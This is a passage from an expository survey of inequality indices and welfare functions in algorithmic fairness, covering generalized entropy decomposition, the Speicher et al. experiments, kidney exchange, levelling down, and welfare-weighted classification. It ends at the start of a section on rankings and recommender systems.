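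For wrongful refusals among the five deserving people, the group averages are 1, 0 and 2/3 under C₁, and 0, 0 and 2/3 under C₂. GE(2) is 0.15 for C₁ and 0.33 for C₂, so C₂ is more unfair by this index, whereas C₁ was worse by the widest gap between groups. But the variance is 0.107 in both cases. The index differs only because the average is lower under C₂, which approves two of the five deserving people, than under C₁, which approves three.

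Speicher and colleagues use another example to show that their measure, unlike a plain gap in error rates, takes group size into account. Group A makes up 70% of the undeserving people and group B 30%. A program that wrongly approves 80% of A and 60% of B has a between-group inequality of 0.06. Swapping the two rates lowers it to 0.04, while the gap stays at 20 points. Here too the variance is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the average benefit. This calculation scores a correct refusal as 1 and a wrongful approval as 0, but an undeserving applicant may well regard the approval as the benefit. Scoring approval as 1 and refusal as 0 reverses the order, and the inequality becomes about 0.008 for the first program and 0.010 for the second.

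### Inequality between groups and within them

The generalized entropy family has a property called subgroup decomposition, which lets one calculation cover both individuals and groups. For any division of people into groups, with n_g members and average benefit μ_g in group g,

GE(α) = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α GE_g(α) + Σ n_g[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

where both sums run over the groups and GE_g(α) is the index within group g. The first sum is the within-group part. The second is the between-group part, which is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average. The Gini index does not split this way. The economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1980 that, among smooth indices that do and that also meet replication and scale invariance, the generalized entropy family is essentially the only choice.

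Under C₁ the group averages are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, which gives a between-group part of 0.025 and leaves 0.175 as inequality within groups. Group 1 contributes nothing, because both its members have a benefit of 1. Group 2 has an internal index of 0.22 and a weight of 0.625, and group 3 has an internal index of about 0.17 and a weight of 0.225. Both have four members, but inequality inside group 2 counts almost three times as much because at α = 2 the weight grows with the square of the group's average benefit. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) points out that the weights are guaranteed to add up to 1 only when α is 0 or 1.

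Under C₂, wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals cancel out within each group, so every group's average benefit is exactly 1. The between-group part is therefore zero, and the whole 0.3 lies within groups, even though approval rates and error rates differ between groups. Jin and colleagues define a stricter condition, equal prediction, which requires wrongful approvals to make up the same fraction of every group, and wrongful refusals to do so too. Equal prediction guarantees a between-group part of zero, but C₂ shows that the converse is false. When the same share of every group deserves approval, equal prediction is equivalent to equal error rates.

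A designer who looked only at inequality between groups would therefore choose C₂ over C₁, and total inequality would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Speicher and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose two designers choose from the same programs under the same accuracy requirement, and one minimizes total inequality while the other minimizes only the between-group part. If the second designer achieves a smaller between-group part, the total must be larger, since otherwise the first designer would have picked that program. The extra inequality is all within groups. Because this result compares the second designer's program with the one that has the least total inequality possible, it does not show that a bank would make its existing program worse by adding a group constraint.

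The split also depends on how finely one divides people. Dividing by race and gender together never gives a smaller between-group part than dividing by race alone, and if every person is a separate group, the between-group part is the whole index. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to cases where nobody has recorded the groups. It replaces each person's group average with an average over the whole population, giving more weight to people who are more similar to that person in a social network. Liu, Do and colleagues also note that the decomposition weights groups by size, and that a designer could give members of small groups more weight. Doing so would abandon anonymity.

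### The 2018 experiments

Speicher and colleagues tested their measure on two data sets. Adult covers 44,434 people, and the favourable label is earning more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS, published by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 5,786 criminal defendants, and the favourable label is not committing a crime within two years. About 25% of people in Adult and 55% in COMPAS have the favourable label. The researchers trained logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest models to predict these labels, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Each model ranked people by their estimated likelihood of having the favourable label and refused those ranked below a threshold.

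A perfect predictor reached zero inequality when it refused exactly the undeserving. With the real models, the inequality index was lowest when they refused nobody and rose steadily as they refused more people, while accuracy rose and then fell.

On COMPAS, the overall index for logistic regression peaked near 0.6, while its between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The peak is close to 0.61, the value the formula gives when everyone is refused and 55% deserve approval. Speicher and colleagues concluded that methods designed to equalize groups may target only a small fraction of the overall unfairness. They suggested that the between-group part is small because there are few groups and many individuals. The between-group share grew when they combined gender, race and age into finer groups.

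A between-group value of 0.01 can still represent a large disparity. If two groups are the same size and the average benefit is 1, the between-group part reaches 0.01 when one group's approval rate is 14 percentage points above the share of its members who deserve approval and the other's is 14 points below, a difference of 28 points between the groups. The value looks small beside the overall index because GE(2) squares deviations, and each individual mistake is a deviation of 1.

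The COMPAS results also show how the index can diverge from accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | GE(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |

The least accurate model has the lowest inequality. The formula above implies that the share of people given the favourable label exceeded the share who deserved it by about 12 percentage points for the random forest and about 4 for the support vector machine.

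In a final experiment, Speicher and colleagues used a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the difference in wrongful refusals between white and non-white defendants, and tightened the limit in twenty steps. Inequality among white defendants rose almost throughout, and overall inequality rose over part of the range. The trade-off therefore occurs in real data, though the experiment covers only one data set and one kind of model.

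These results date from 2018, and later researchers kept the decomposition. Jin and colleagues identified when the between-group part vanishes, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) presents the decomposition as the index's most interesting property because it measures both kinds of bias at once.

### Why approving everyone can come out fairest

The models' inequality was lowest when they refused nobody because of the way the index works. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical to a bank, and 20 of them would repay. The most accurate policy is to refuse them all, which is right 80% of the time. The table compares this policy with four alternatives. It gives the average result for random approval, and the last two alternatives would need information that separates the applicants.

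| Program | Benefits | Accuracy | GE(2) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 people at 0, 80 at 1 | 80% | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Approve everyone | 20 at 1, 80 at 2 | 20% | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Approve each person with probability 80% | 4 at 0, 32 at 1, 64 at 2 | 32% | 0.063 | 0.32 |
| Get every decision wrong | 20 at 0, 80 at 2 | 0% | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| Approve 10 of the deserving and nobody else | 10 at 0, 90 at 1 | 90% | 0.056 | 0.09 |

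Approving everyone has the lowest index in the table, although it is wrong about 80 people. Speicher and colleagues include this result in an appendix and prove that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. If only one applicant in a hundred deserves approval, approving everyone is right 1% of the time, yet its index is about a quarter of that of refusing everyone.

The transfer principle does not produce this ranking, because it compares only vectors with the same total, and the totals here are 80 and 180. Approving everyone instead of refusing everyone adds one unit to each person's benefit, so the variance, which meets the strict transfer principle, is the same in both cases. GE(2) divides that variance by twice the squared average. The squared average is 0.64 when the bank refuses everyone and 3.24 when it approves everyone. Scale invariance requires a correction of this kind.

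Choosing another relative index would not help. Multiplying the benefits from refusing everyone by 2.25 leaves any scale-invariant index unchanged and puts 20 people at 0 and 80 at 2.25. If each of the 80 then gives up 0.25, each of the 20 can receive 1, which produces the benefit vector for approving everyone. Any index that meets scale invariance and the strict transfer principle must therefore give the lower value to approving everyone. Scale invariance also explains why refusing everyone ties with getting every decision wrong, because the second benefit vector is twice the first.

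Speicher and colleagues had criticised an earlier definition of individual fairness, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, on similar grounds. Under that definition, people who are similar for the purpose at hand must receive similar outcomes, so releasing every defendant before trial counts as fair whether or not they deserve release. Under the new index, releasing everyone is not perfectly fair when some defendants do not deserve release, but it can still be the least unfair option.

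Better information can also make the index worse. Suppose 85 of 100 applicants would repay and the bank approves them all. New information then lets the bank identify a group of 20 applicants, of whom only 9 would repay, and it refuses all 20. Accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, but the index worsens from 0.048 to 0.071.

One could reply that the index doesn't have to be minimized on its own. Speicher and colleagues pair it with an accuracy requirement, which can rule out approving everyone. Jin and colleagues instead minimize the error rate subject to a limit on the index, and allow random choice between simpler programs. With the 100 identical applicants, the only simple programs are to refuse everyone and to approve everyone. Under a benefit scale of 1, 2 and 3, which meets Jin and colleagues' conditions, refusing everyone gives an index of 0.025 and approving everyone gives 0.010. If a regulator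 set the limit at 0.015, the most accurate way to comply would be to approve everyone about two times in three. The error rate would rise from 20% to about 60%.

A measure based on welfare rather than inequality would not divide each person's benefit by the average, so it would not penalize refusing everyone in that way. It would still give approving everyone a higher value than refusing everyone, because every applicant gains under this benefit equation. The equation leaves out the bank's losses on 80 bad loans.

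### Where zero lies, and who decides desert

An income of zero means having no money. A benefit of zero has no such fixed meaning, and Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that designers could choose other values. Jin and colleagues write the equation in a more general form:

benefit = a(prediction − true label) + c

A person's benefit is c − a for a wrongful refusal, c for a correct decision and c + a for a wrongful approval. Under scale invariance, multiplying a and c by the same positive number leaves measured inequality unchanged. Changing the ratio c/a can alter it, because the ratio determines how far the benefits lie from zero relative to the gaps between them.

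Changing the ratio can reverse a ranking. On the original scale of 0, 1 and 2, approving everyone has a lower index than the 90% accurate program in the table above, 0.025 against 0.056. On a scale of 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the same gaps between outcomes, approving everyone has a slightly higher index, 0.0055 against 0.0054. According to Jin and colleagues, a statistical reason to choose a large ratio is that an index calculated from a sample will then be closer to its true value. They warn that too large a ratio makes the index so small that unfairness is hard to detect. Neither consideration helps determine which program is fairer, even though the choice of ratio can change which one the index ranks as fairer.

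The spacing between outcomes also needs a justification. The equation treats an undeserved approval as a gain equal in size to the loss from an undeserved refusal. A borrower who will default may see it differently. With a wrongful refusal at 0 and a correct decision at 1, the value assigned to a wrongful approval settles the bank's choice:

| Value of a wrongful approval | Index for refusing everyone | Index for approving everyone |
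|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 2.0 |

The order reverses when the value falls below 0.375. Speicher and colleagues allow the benefit to reflect either the person's own preferences or the good of society. In a criminal case these can conflict, because every defendant would prefer to be labelled low risk, while the public has an interest in correct labels.

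Speicher and colleagues assume that the labels in the data reflect the truth and treat them as what each person deserves. In the Adult dataset, this means that someone deserves the favourable prediction because they already earn more than $50,000. If an employer underpays a woman and the program correctly predicts her low income, she receives a benefit of 1, the same as a man whose high income it correctly predicts. A perfect predictor therefore always has an index of zero, however unfair the process that produced the labels. In lending, the labels are also incomplete, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Measuring accuracy also cannot determine whether merit or need should affect a person's claim at all.

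### The index in fairness toolkits

At least three toolkits include the index with the same benefit equation. AIF360, an open-source library that IBM started, calculates it from the true labels and the predictions and sets α to 2 by default. Another function in AIF360 calculates the between-group part. Jurity, a library from the investment firm Fidelity, also includes the index, as Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* explains. Fairlearn's *API Docs*, as of August 2025, list standard performance measures and comparisons between groups, such as differences in approval or error rates between men and women, but no index of inequality among individuals.

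Amazon's cloud business, AWS, included the index in SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models for bias. AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* warns that the index is zero both when every prediction is correct and when every prediction is a wrongful approval. In the second case everyone has a benefit of 2, so a program that is wrong about everybody gets a perfect score. The page also gives the index a range of 0 to 0.5, which is too narrow. The COMPAS results reached about 0.6, and the index exceeds 0.5 whenever a program refuses everyone and more than half of them deserve approval. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it.

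### A patient's share of accuracy

Some applications avoid the question of desert by using accuracy as the benefit. In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) assessed 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Every patient has an interest in an accurate outline, so nobody needs to decide who deserves one. The researchers compared each model's outlines with experts' outlines for 576 patients, using seven performance measures in each of four tumour regions. This gave up to 28 benefit vectors per model, and they calculated seven inequality indices for each.

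The indices included the Gini, the Theil index, GE(2) and the Atkinson index with ε = 0.5, as well as two that meet only the weak form of the transfer principle. One of these, the Hoover index, is half the average distance from the mean, divided by the mean, which makes it a rescaled version of the statistic that Dalton rejected. The other, the Palma ratio, divides the share of the best-off 10% by the share of the worst-off 40%, so transfers within either group do not change it.

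More accurate models also tended to treat patients more evenly. One model from a 2023 competition ranked first for both accuracy and evenness, and the same four models led the combined ranking whether performance counted for 90% of the score or 10%. But differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure, compared with 4% to 22% for differences between models.

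An inequality index is useful here because it needs no demographic data, which medical device makers often fail to report. Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, 95.5% of which had no demographic reporting. But because the index is anonymous, it cannot show which patients fared badly. Ruffle and colleagues had to use regression to find that the models did worse on patients who had only had a biopsy. The regression also showed that the models outlined two of the tumour regions much less well in patients with tumours other than glioblastoma, which made up 90.5% of the sample. The benchmark is also uncertain, because experts' outlines of one tumour region typically overlap with each other by only about 0.75 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

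The formulas work on any list of non-negative numbers, whether or not the numbers describe how people fare. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses a Gini index to measure how unevenly image classifiers resist deliberate tampering across categories of picture. On one standard data set, "cat" was the weakest category in 76% of the models tested. This can help an engineer find a weak point, but a category of picture has no welfare, so the moral argument for transfers does not apply.

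Where zero is set also affects the medical results. For indices that are undefined at zero, Ruffle and colleagues shifted the distribution so that its minimum was 0.000001. This shift barely changes the index if the lowest score is already zero, but it can change it greatly otherwise. Overlap scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have a Theil index of 0.02, and subtracting 0.6 from each raises it to 0.46.

Two of the seven performance measures are distances between the model's outline and the expert's, so a higher number means a worse result. The transfer principle still works for these, because moving a millimetre of error from a patient with a large error to one with a small error narrows the spread. Scale invariance works less well. Suppose four patients have errors of 4, 4, 4 and 8 millimetres, for which GE(2) is 0.06. A model that added 4 millimetres to every patient's error would rank lower on performance,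 but its GE(2) would fall to 0.02, so it would rank higher on equity.

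## Why helping the worse-off should count as fairer, and at what cost to the total

Adding the same error to every patient's result makes a tumour-outlining model do better on a relative inequality index, although no patient has a reason to want the added error. Whether to accept an index's ranking therefore depends on why moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one should count as an improvement. Philosophers and economists give four main reasons, each relying on facts about income that may not hold for a loan approval, a place in a ranking or a score.

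### Diminishing returns

Dalton argued that each further pound adds less to a person's welfare, so a pound does more good for someone poorer. The same may be true of hours of home care, if the first hour goes on washing and dressing and the fifth on company. A loan approval is different because an applicant gets one or none, so there is no second approval that could be worth less than the first.

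A loan may be worth less to an applicant with a higher income. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018) analyses lending on this assumption. Suppose a loan gives an applicant 10,000 to spend, and welfare is the logarithm of the money available. An applicant who earns 20,000 gains ln(30/20), or about 0.41, while one who earns 80,000 gains ln(90/80), or about 0.12. Dalton's argument then supports lending to the poorer applicant. But the benefit vector contains only approvals and refusals, so an index computed from it has the same value whichever of the two gets the loan.

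With scores, the benefit of an extra point can rise as the score rises. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 660, and two applicants have 600 and 700. Moving 50 points from the higher to the lower leaves both at 650, so the lender makes no loans instead of one. If the scores had been 640 and 700, moving 30 points would have put both applicants at 670 and produced two loans. Exposure may work the same way. If each of three sellers needs 40 of every 100 views to cover its costs, a ranking that gives them 60, 30 and 10 views keeps one in business, while an equal split would leave all three with too few views to survive.

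### Comparing two people's claims

The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the transfer principle without assuming diminishing returns. Adler (2013), in *Equity by the Numbers*, weighs the recipient's claim in favour of a transfer against the giver's claim in opposition. In his view a claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain or lose, and stronger if the person is worse off. He concludes that a transfer is justified under six conditions:

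- The recipient has less of the thing that changes hands.
- The recipient is worse off overall.
- The recipient is not responsible for being worse off.
- The recipient gains at least as much well-being as the giver loses.
- The recipient does not end up better off than the giver.
- Nobody else's well-being changes.

If an hour of care would benefit two people equally, Adler's argument gives a reason to move it from the better-off person to the worse-off one, but Dalton's does not.

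Adler admits that even income often fails these conditions. Someone with less money may have better health or a happier life, and a person's relative income may affect how the neighbours feel. The benefits an algorithm allocates are narrower than income, so they are an even poorer guide to who is worse off. A lender may refuse credit to an applicant who is much richer than one it accepts. If an approval is moved from one applicant to another who will default, the second may gain less than the first loses, and the lender loses too.

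Transfers of scores can also hurt bystanders. Suppose three job applicants have scores of 100, 85 and 80, and the employer interviews the top two. Moving 8 points from the first applicant to the last changes the scores to 92, 85 and 88. The first applicant still scores higher than the last, as the axiom requires, but the second applicant no longer gets an interview, even though their score hasn't changed.

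Some economists reject the principle even when nobody else is affected. Moving 10 units from the best-off person to the middle one turns (10, 80, 100) into (10, 90, 90), which leaves the person with 10 further behind the middle one. Adler replies that this person is neither better nor worse off. If the same person had 150 instead of 10, (150, 90, 90) would presumably be better than (150, 80, 100), and he sees no reason why an unaffected person's level should reverse that judgement.

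Those who find this unconvincing can use a weaker condition by the economists Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes, described in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021). It covers only transfers in which everyone at or above some rank gives the same amount and everyone at or below some lower rank receives the same amount. For example, starting from (10, 80, 100), the person with 100 might give 5 units to each of the other two, producing (15, 85, 90).

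### Choosing without knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked how a person would arrange society without knowing which of its members they would be. Harsanyi gave this person an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. If they dislike risk, they will also prefer an equal division of any given total. Rawls thought the person had no basis for assigning such chances, and concluded that they would allow only inequalities that most benefited the least advantaged.

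Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a formula that runs from one position to the other. If ℓᵢ is the harm that a model's error does to person i, the designer minimizes

(1/λ) × ln[(e^(λℓ₁) + … + e^(λℓₙ)) / n]

When λ is close to zero, this measure is nearly the average harm, and as λ grows it approaches the largest harm. For harms of 1 and 3, it is close to 2 when λ is small, about 2.43 when λ = 1, and near 3 when λ is large.

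The argument from risk suits a one-time, high-stakes decision, such as a mortgage. It has less force for a seller whose position on a site changes every day, because good and bad days average out. For a medical risk score, it does not support equality at all. A prudent person who did not know which patient they would be would want an accurate score, and a score that was the same for everyone would be useless to them.

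Rigobon also points out that people in a data set know more than Rawls's chooser would. From being included, they may know that they are applying for a high-interest loan or have been in prison. Rawls put basic liberties and equal access to positions ahead of helping the worst-off. A designer who borrows only the principle of helping the worst-off assumes that society already secures the other two, and Rigobon doubts that it does.

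### Levelling down

The remaining reason is that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any effect on welfare, claims or risk. Chen and Hooker report that some philosophers think people have a basic duty to pursue equality for its own sake, while others object to inequality only where it lowers total utility. The first view is most plausible where unequal treatment implies that some people count for less, as unequal chances of getting a kidney might. It is much less plausible for two sellers with different numbers of views, or for two borrowers whose different scores reflect different records.

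In the levelling-down objection, Derek Parfit and other philosophers argue that if inequality is bad in itself, reducing everyone to the level of the worst-off is an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Many egalitarians accept this but answer that equality is only one value among several, so the change can still be much worse overall. But an algorithm that only minimizes an inequality index does not account for any other value.

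Kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, is one example. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) treat each patient's chance of a match as the benefit. They note that matching nobody gives a Gini index of 0, the best possible score. Strictly, the index is undefined in that case because the formula divides zero by zero, but giving every patient a 1% chance of a match would produce an index of exactly 0.

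Group fairness metrics have the same weakness. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall (the share of future cancers it flags) for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that recall is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. The designer can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which raises their recall to 80% but causes more false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the designer can still close the gap by reclassifying uncertain white patients as low risk. The system then misses ten more cancers among every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, and this second change helps no Black patient.

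Two groups' rates can be equal at any level, including 0% and 100%. Designers usually pick the most accurate model among those with equal rates. Accuracy falls least when they change the decisions the model is least certain about, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is therefore usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data with somewhat more complex models. Under each of three equality constraints, the better-performing group's rate fell while the other group's rose. A method from AIF360 had the same effect on German credit data. The researchers add that fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, so a reader cannot tell whether it narrowed because one group did better or because the other did worse.

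The transfer principle does not recommend levelling down, because it compares only distributions with the same total. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, each scan it withholds from one group can go to the other, which is a transfer. In the cancer example, nobody gains what the white patients lose, so the total falls. Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the requirement of equal rates with a minimum rate for every group, since making one group worse off does not help another reach its minimum.

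### Bringing the total back in

Another reply is to keep the transfer principle and add the Pareto condition, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No inequality index can meet this condition, because giving more to one person in an equal group raises the index. A Schur-concave welfare function can meet it if the function also rises whenever anyone's benefit rises.

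Another example from Chang and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Seven patients can take part in exchanges of three. The programme can run two exchanges at once, matching six patients and leaving one out, or it can run a different, single exchange that includes the seventh patient and two of the others. It can also choose between the two plans by lottery.

| Rule | Chance of the single exchange | Worst-off patient's chance of a match | Average number matched | Gini |
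|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match as many as possible | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.143 |
| Minimize the Gini index | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.143 |
| Maximize the product of the chances | 1/5 | 1/5 | 5.4 | 0.148 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 0.159 |

Minimizing the Gini index leaves one patient with no chance of a kidney. The product of the chances, which economists call Nash welfare, is zero if anyone has no chance, so maximizing it always gives that patient some chance. Here, doing so reduces the average number of matches by 0.6, while leximin reduces it by 1.5. Chang and colleagues also prove that when exchanges involve at most three patients, a programme can include any patient who belongs to a possible exchange without falling more than three matches below the maximum. This example reaches that limit, since the single exchange matches three people instead of six.

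### Heidari and colleagues' welfare constraint

In the same year that Speicher and colleagues proposed inequality indices, several of the same researchers argued that equality was not enough. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, proposed judging an algorithm by the expected utility of a risk-averse person who might turn out to be anyone it affects. They start from four axioms of welfare economics:

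- Monotonicity: welfare rises when everyone becomes better off.
- Symmetry: only the amounts matter, as under anonymity.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who fare the same under two options do not affect which option ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

The independence axiom for unconcerned agents incorporates Adler's reply about the person on 10. The axiom also excludes welfare functions based on the Gini index, which weight each person by rank.

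If a welfare function is also continuous, so that tiny changes in benefits cannot make it jump, these axioms leave only one family of functions. Welfare is the sum over everyone of b^α if α is positive, ln b if α is zero, and −b^α if α is negative, where b is a person's benefit and α is a parameter the designer chooses. The strict transfer principle holds whenever α is below 1. As α falls toward −∞, the ranking approaches leximin. For benefit vectors with the same average, the family gives the same ranking as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − α.

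The parameter also determines how much of the total a designer may give up to help the worse-off. A small amount of extra care for someone with 10 hours counts (40/10)^(1−α) times as much as the same amount for someone with 40. That is twice as much at α = 0.5, four times at α = 0 and sixteen times at α = −1. At α = 0, taking an hour from the better-off person is therefore worthwhile if more than about a quarter of an hour reaches the other.

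Heidari and colleagues show how their approach differs from an inequality index by comparing models that each affect five people. Model A gives everyone a benefit of 0.8. Model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A is more equal by every inequality index, but the researchers consider D better because four people gain and the fifth loses only 0.02.

Neither the Pareto condition nor the transfer principle settles this case. The heights of the generalized Lorenz curves are as follows.

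| Worst-off people included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.480 | 0.640 | 0.800 |
| Model D | 0.156 | 0.336 | 0.520 | 0.740 | 1.000 |

Model A's curve is higher at the first point and lower at all the others, so the curves cross and the choice between the models depends on α. One can compare the models by finding the equal amount per person that would be as good as D, which is exactly 0.8 for Model A.

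| α | Equal amount as good as D | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | D |
| 0 | 0.984 | D |
| −1 | 0.969 | D |
| −10 | 0.882 | D |
| −100 | 0.793 | A |
| Leximin | 0.780 | A |

The ranking of A and D reverses at an α of about −64. There, a small gain for the person on 0.78 counts more than 10,000 times as much as the same gain for the person on 0.9, a weighting hardly anyone would defend. But leximin, the limit of the family, has many defenders, and it selects A. Heidari and colleagues restrict α to values between 0 and 1, where D always ranks higher. Their title uses Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", but the reasoning in that range is Harsanyi's, and Rawls's own rule favours A.

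To build the idea into a program, Heidari and colleagues minimize prediction error while requiring that average utility reach a floor, τ. For a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, the problem is

minimize Σ(predictionᵢ − true valueᵢ)², subject to Σ(predictionᵢ − true valueᵢ + 1)^α ≥ τn

where n is the number of people. Both parts are convex, so a computer can find the best solution efficiently and need not worry about getting stuck at a merely local one. This depends on benefits that are linear in the prediction. For yes-or-no predictions that is no restriction, because a linear formula can assign any four values to the four combinations of decision and true label.

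They tested the method on COMPAS and on a data set about crime in US communities, where the model predicts a number. On COMPAS, a wrongful refusal was assigned a benefit of 0, a correct decision 1 and a wrongful approval 1.5. Five standard classifiers ranked in the same order by welfare and by the Atkinson index, as expected given that their average benefits all lay between 0.89 and 0.97.

As the researchers raised the floor, both accuracy and the Atkinson index fell. The racial gap in wrongful refusals shrank, reaching zero once everyone received a label at least as good as their true one. On the crime data, the gap between the average predictions for mostly white and mostly non-white neighbourhoods narrowed at first, then widened again to about its original size.

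The models' constant term explains these results. As the floor rose, the method increased this term, adding more to every prediction. This raises welfare and lowers the Atkinson index without narrowing any gap, just as approving everyone lowered GE(2). The fall in the index is therefore weak evidence that the constraint brings people closer together, but it is evidence that the constraint does not level down, which a limit on the index alone could not guarantee. Only the accuracy objective stops the method from approving everyone, which would maximize welfare even if a perfect predictor were available.

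### When the numbers measure harm

Most learning programs minimize a loss, such as the size of an error, and have no natural measure of benefit. It might seem enough to put the loss into a welfare function and minimize the result. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows why this fails. Cousins works with the power mean,

[(x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n]^(1/p)

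which ranks benefit vectors in the same way as Heidari and colleagues' family with α = p, but comes out in the same units as the benefits. For benefits, the transfer principle requires p to be at most 1.

Suppose a formula misjudges the hours of care that two clients need. It can be wrong by 1 hour for one client and 3 for the other, or by 2 hours for each. With p = 0.5, the power mean is 1.87 for the unequal errors and 2 for the equal ones. A program that minimized this mean would choose the unequal errors, although p = 0.5 favours equality when the numbers are benefits. With p = 2, the means are 2.24 and 2, and the program would choose the equal errors.

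Cousins therefore defines "malfare", a measure of overall harm, and mirrors the transfer axiom so that spreading the same total harm more evenly must not increase malfare. This requires p to be at least 1. The plain average (p = 1) is the only member of the family acceptable for both benefits and harms.

One could instead turn harms into benefits by subtracting them from some large number, but the choice of number would affect the ranking. Suppose the formula's errors are either 2 and 2 hours or 0.5 and 3 hours. Subtracting from 4 gives benefits of (2, 2) or (3.5, 1), and Nash welfare is higher for the equal pair. Subtracting from 10 gives (8, 8) or (9.5, 7), and Nash welfare is higher for the unequal pair. The ranking changes when the number passes 5, and as the number grows without limit, only the total error matters. Some losses have no upper limit, so no number would be large enough to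 keep every benefit positive.

Rigobon's formula avoids this problem because adding the same amount to everyone's harm adds that amount to the result. In exchange, it gives up independence of scale, so a designer who recorded the errors in minutes instead of hours would have to change λ to get the same ranking.

Measuring harms rather than benefits also makes estimates from samples more reliable. Suppose everyone in one group benefits from a program, but only 1% of another group does. Nash welfare is then the square root of 1 × 0.01, or 0.1. If we sample 100 people from the second group, there is a 37% chance that none of them benefits, which makes the estimate zero. Cousins proves that malfare avoids this problem. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and we sample 1,000 people from each of five groups, estimated malfare is within about 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability, for any permitted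 value of p.

That guarantee covers one fixed model, and training a model on the same data is harder. Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult data to minimize malfare across five racial groups, with p running from 1 to 32. As p rose, the loss for white and Asian people generally increased and the loss for the other groups fell. Most of the improvement went at first to Black people, who made up 9.6% of the data, and later to Native Americans, who made up just under 1%. But the improvement for small groups was partly due to overfitting, as the models fitted the few hundred Native Americans in the training data much better than new ones.

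### Welfare weights behind a parity constraint

A designer who never writes down a welfare function may still be using one implicitly. Hu and Chen imagine a planner who gives each person's welfare a weight and distributes a fixed number of loans to maximize the weighted total. The planner lends first to the people whose weight times gain is highest. For any classifier, some set of weights would lead the planner to make the same decisions.

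For two applicants with the same score, the implied weight on each one's welfare is inversely proportional to how much they gain from the loan. In the earlier example, a loan was worth about 3.4 times as much to the applicant earning 20,000 as to the one earning 80,000. A bank that is indifferent between them treats the richer applicant's welfare as about 3.4 times as important. This reverses the priority that Adler argues for, even though the bank treats equal scores equally. Weights can be found to fit any set of decisions, so finding them doesn't justify the decisions. It only lets us ask whether anyone would openly defend those weights.

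*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) examines what happens when a designer tightens a group fairness constraint. Hu and Chen measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision. They study support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with a boundary, under a limit on how far the scores may vary with group membership. They prove that any limit above zero that affects the result can be tightened in a way that makes neither group better off. Sometimes tightening makes both worse off. For example, a lender might go from approving 60% of one group and 50% of the other to approving 45% of each, which closes the gap but violates the Pareto condition.

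*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) shows that a lender that maximizes profit under a parity constraint behaves like one that maximizes a mixture of profit and welfare. The implied welfare weights are positive for members of the disadvantaged group and negative for members of the advantaged group. A negative weight means that a gain to a person counts as a loss to society. No welfare function that satisfies monotonicity has such weights, and a lender who applied them would turn away some profitable borrowers from the advantaged group even if nobody else got a loan as a result.

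## Lorenz dominance in rankings, recommendations and learned policies

The welfare functions described so far each cover one population, such as a bank's applicants. A recommender system, which chooses what each user of a service sees and in what order, affects two populations. On a music service, listeners want songs they like and musicians want to be heard. A song can move up a listener's list only if another moves down.

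### Exposure and relevance

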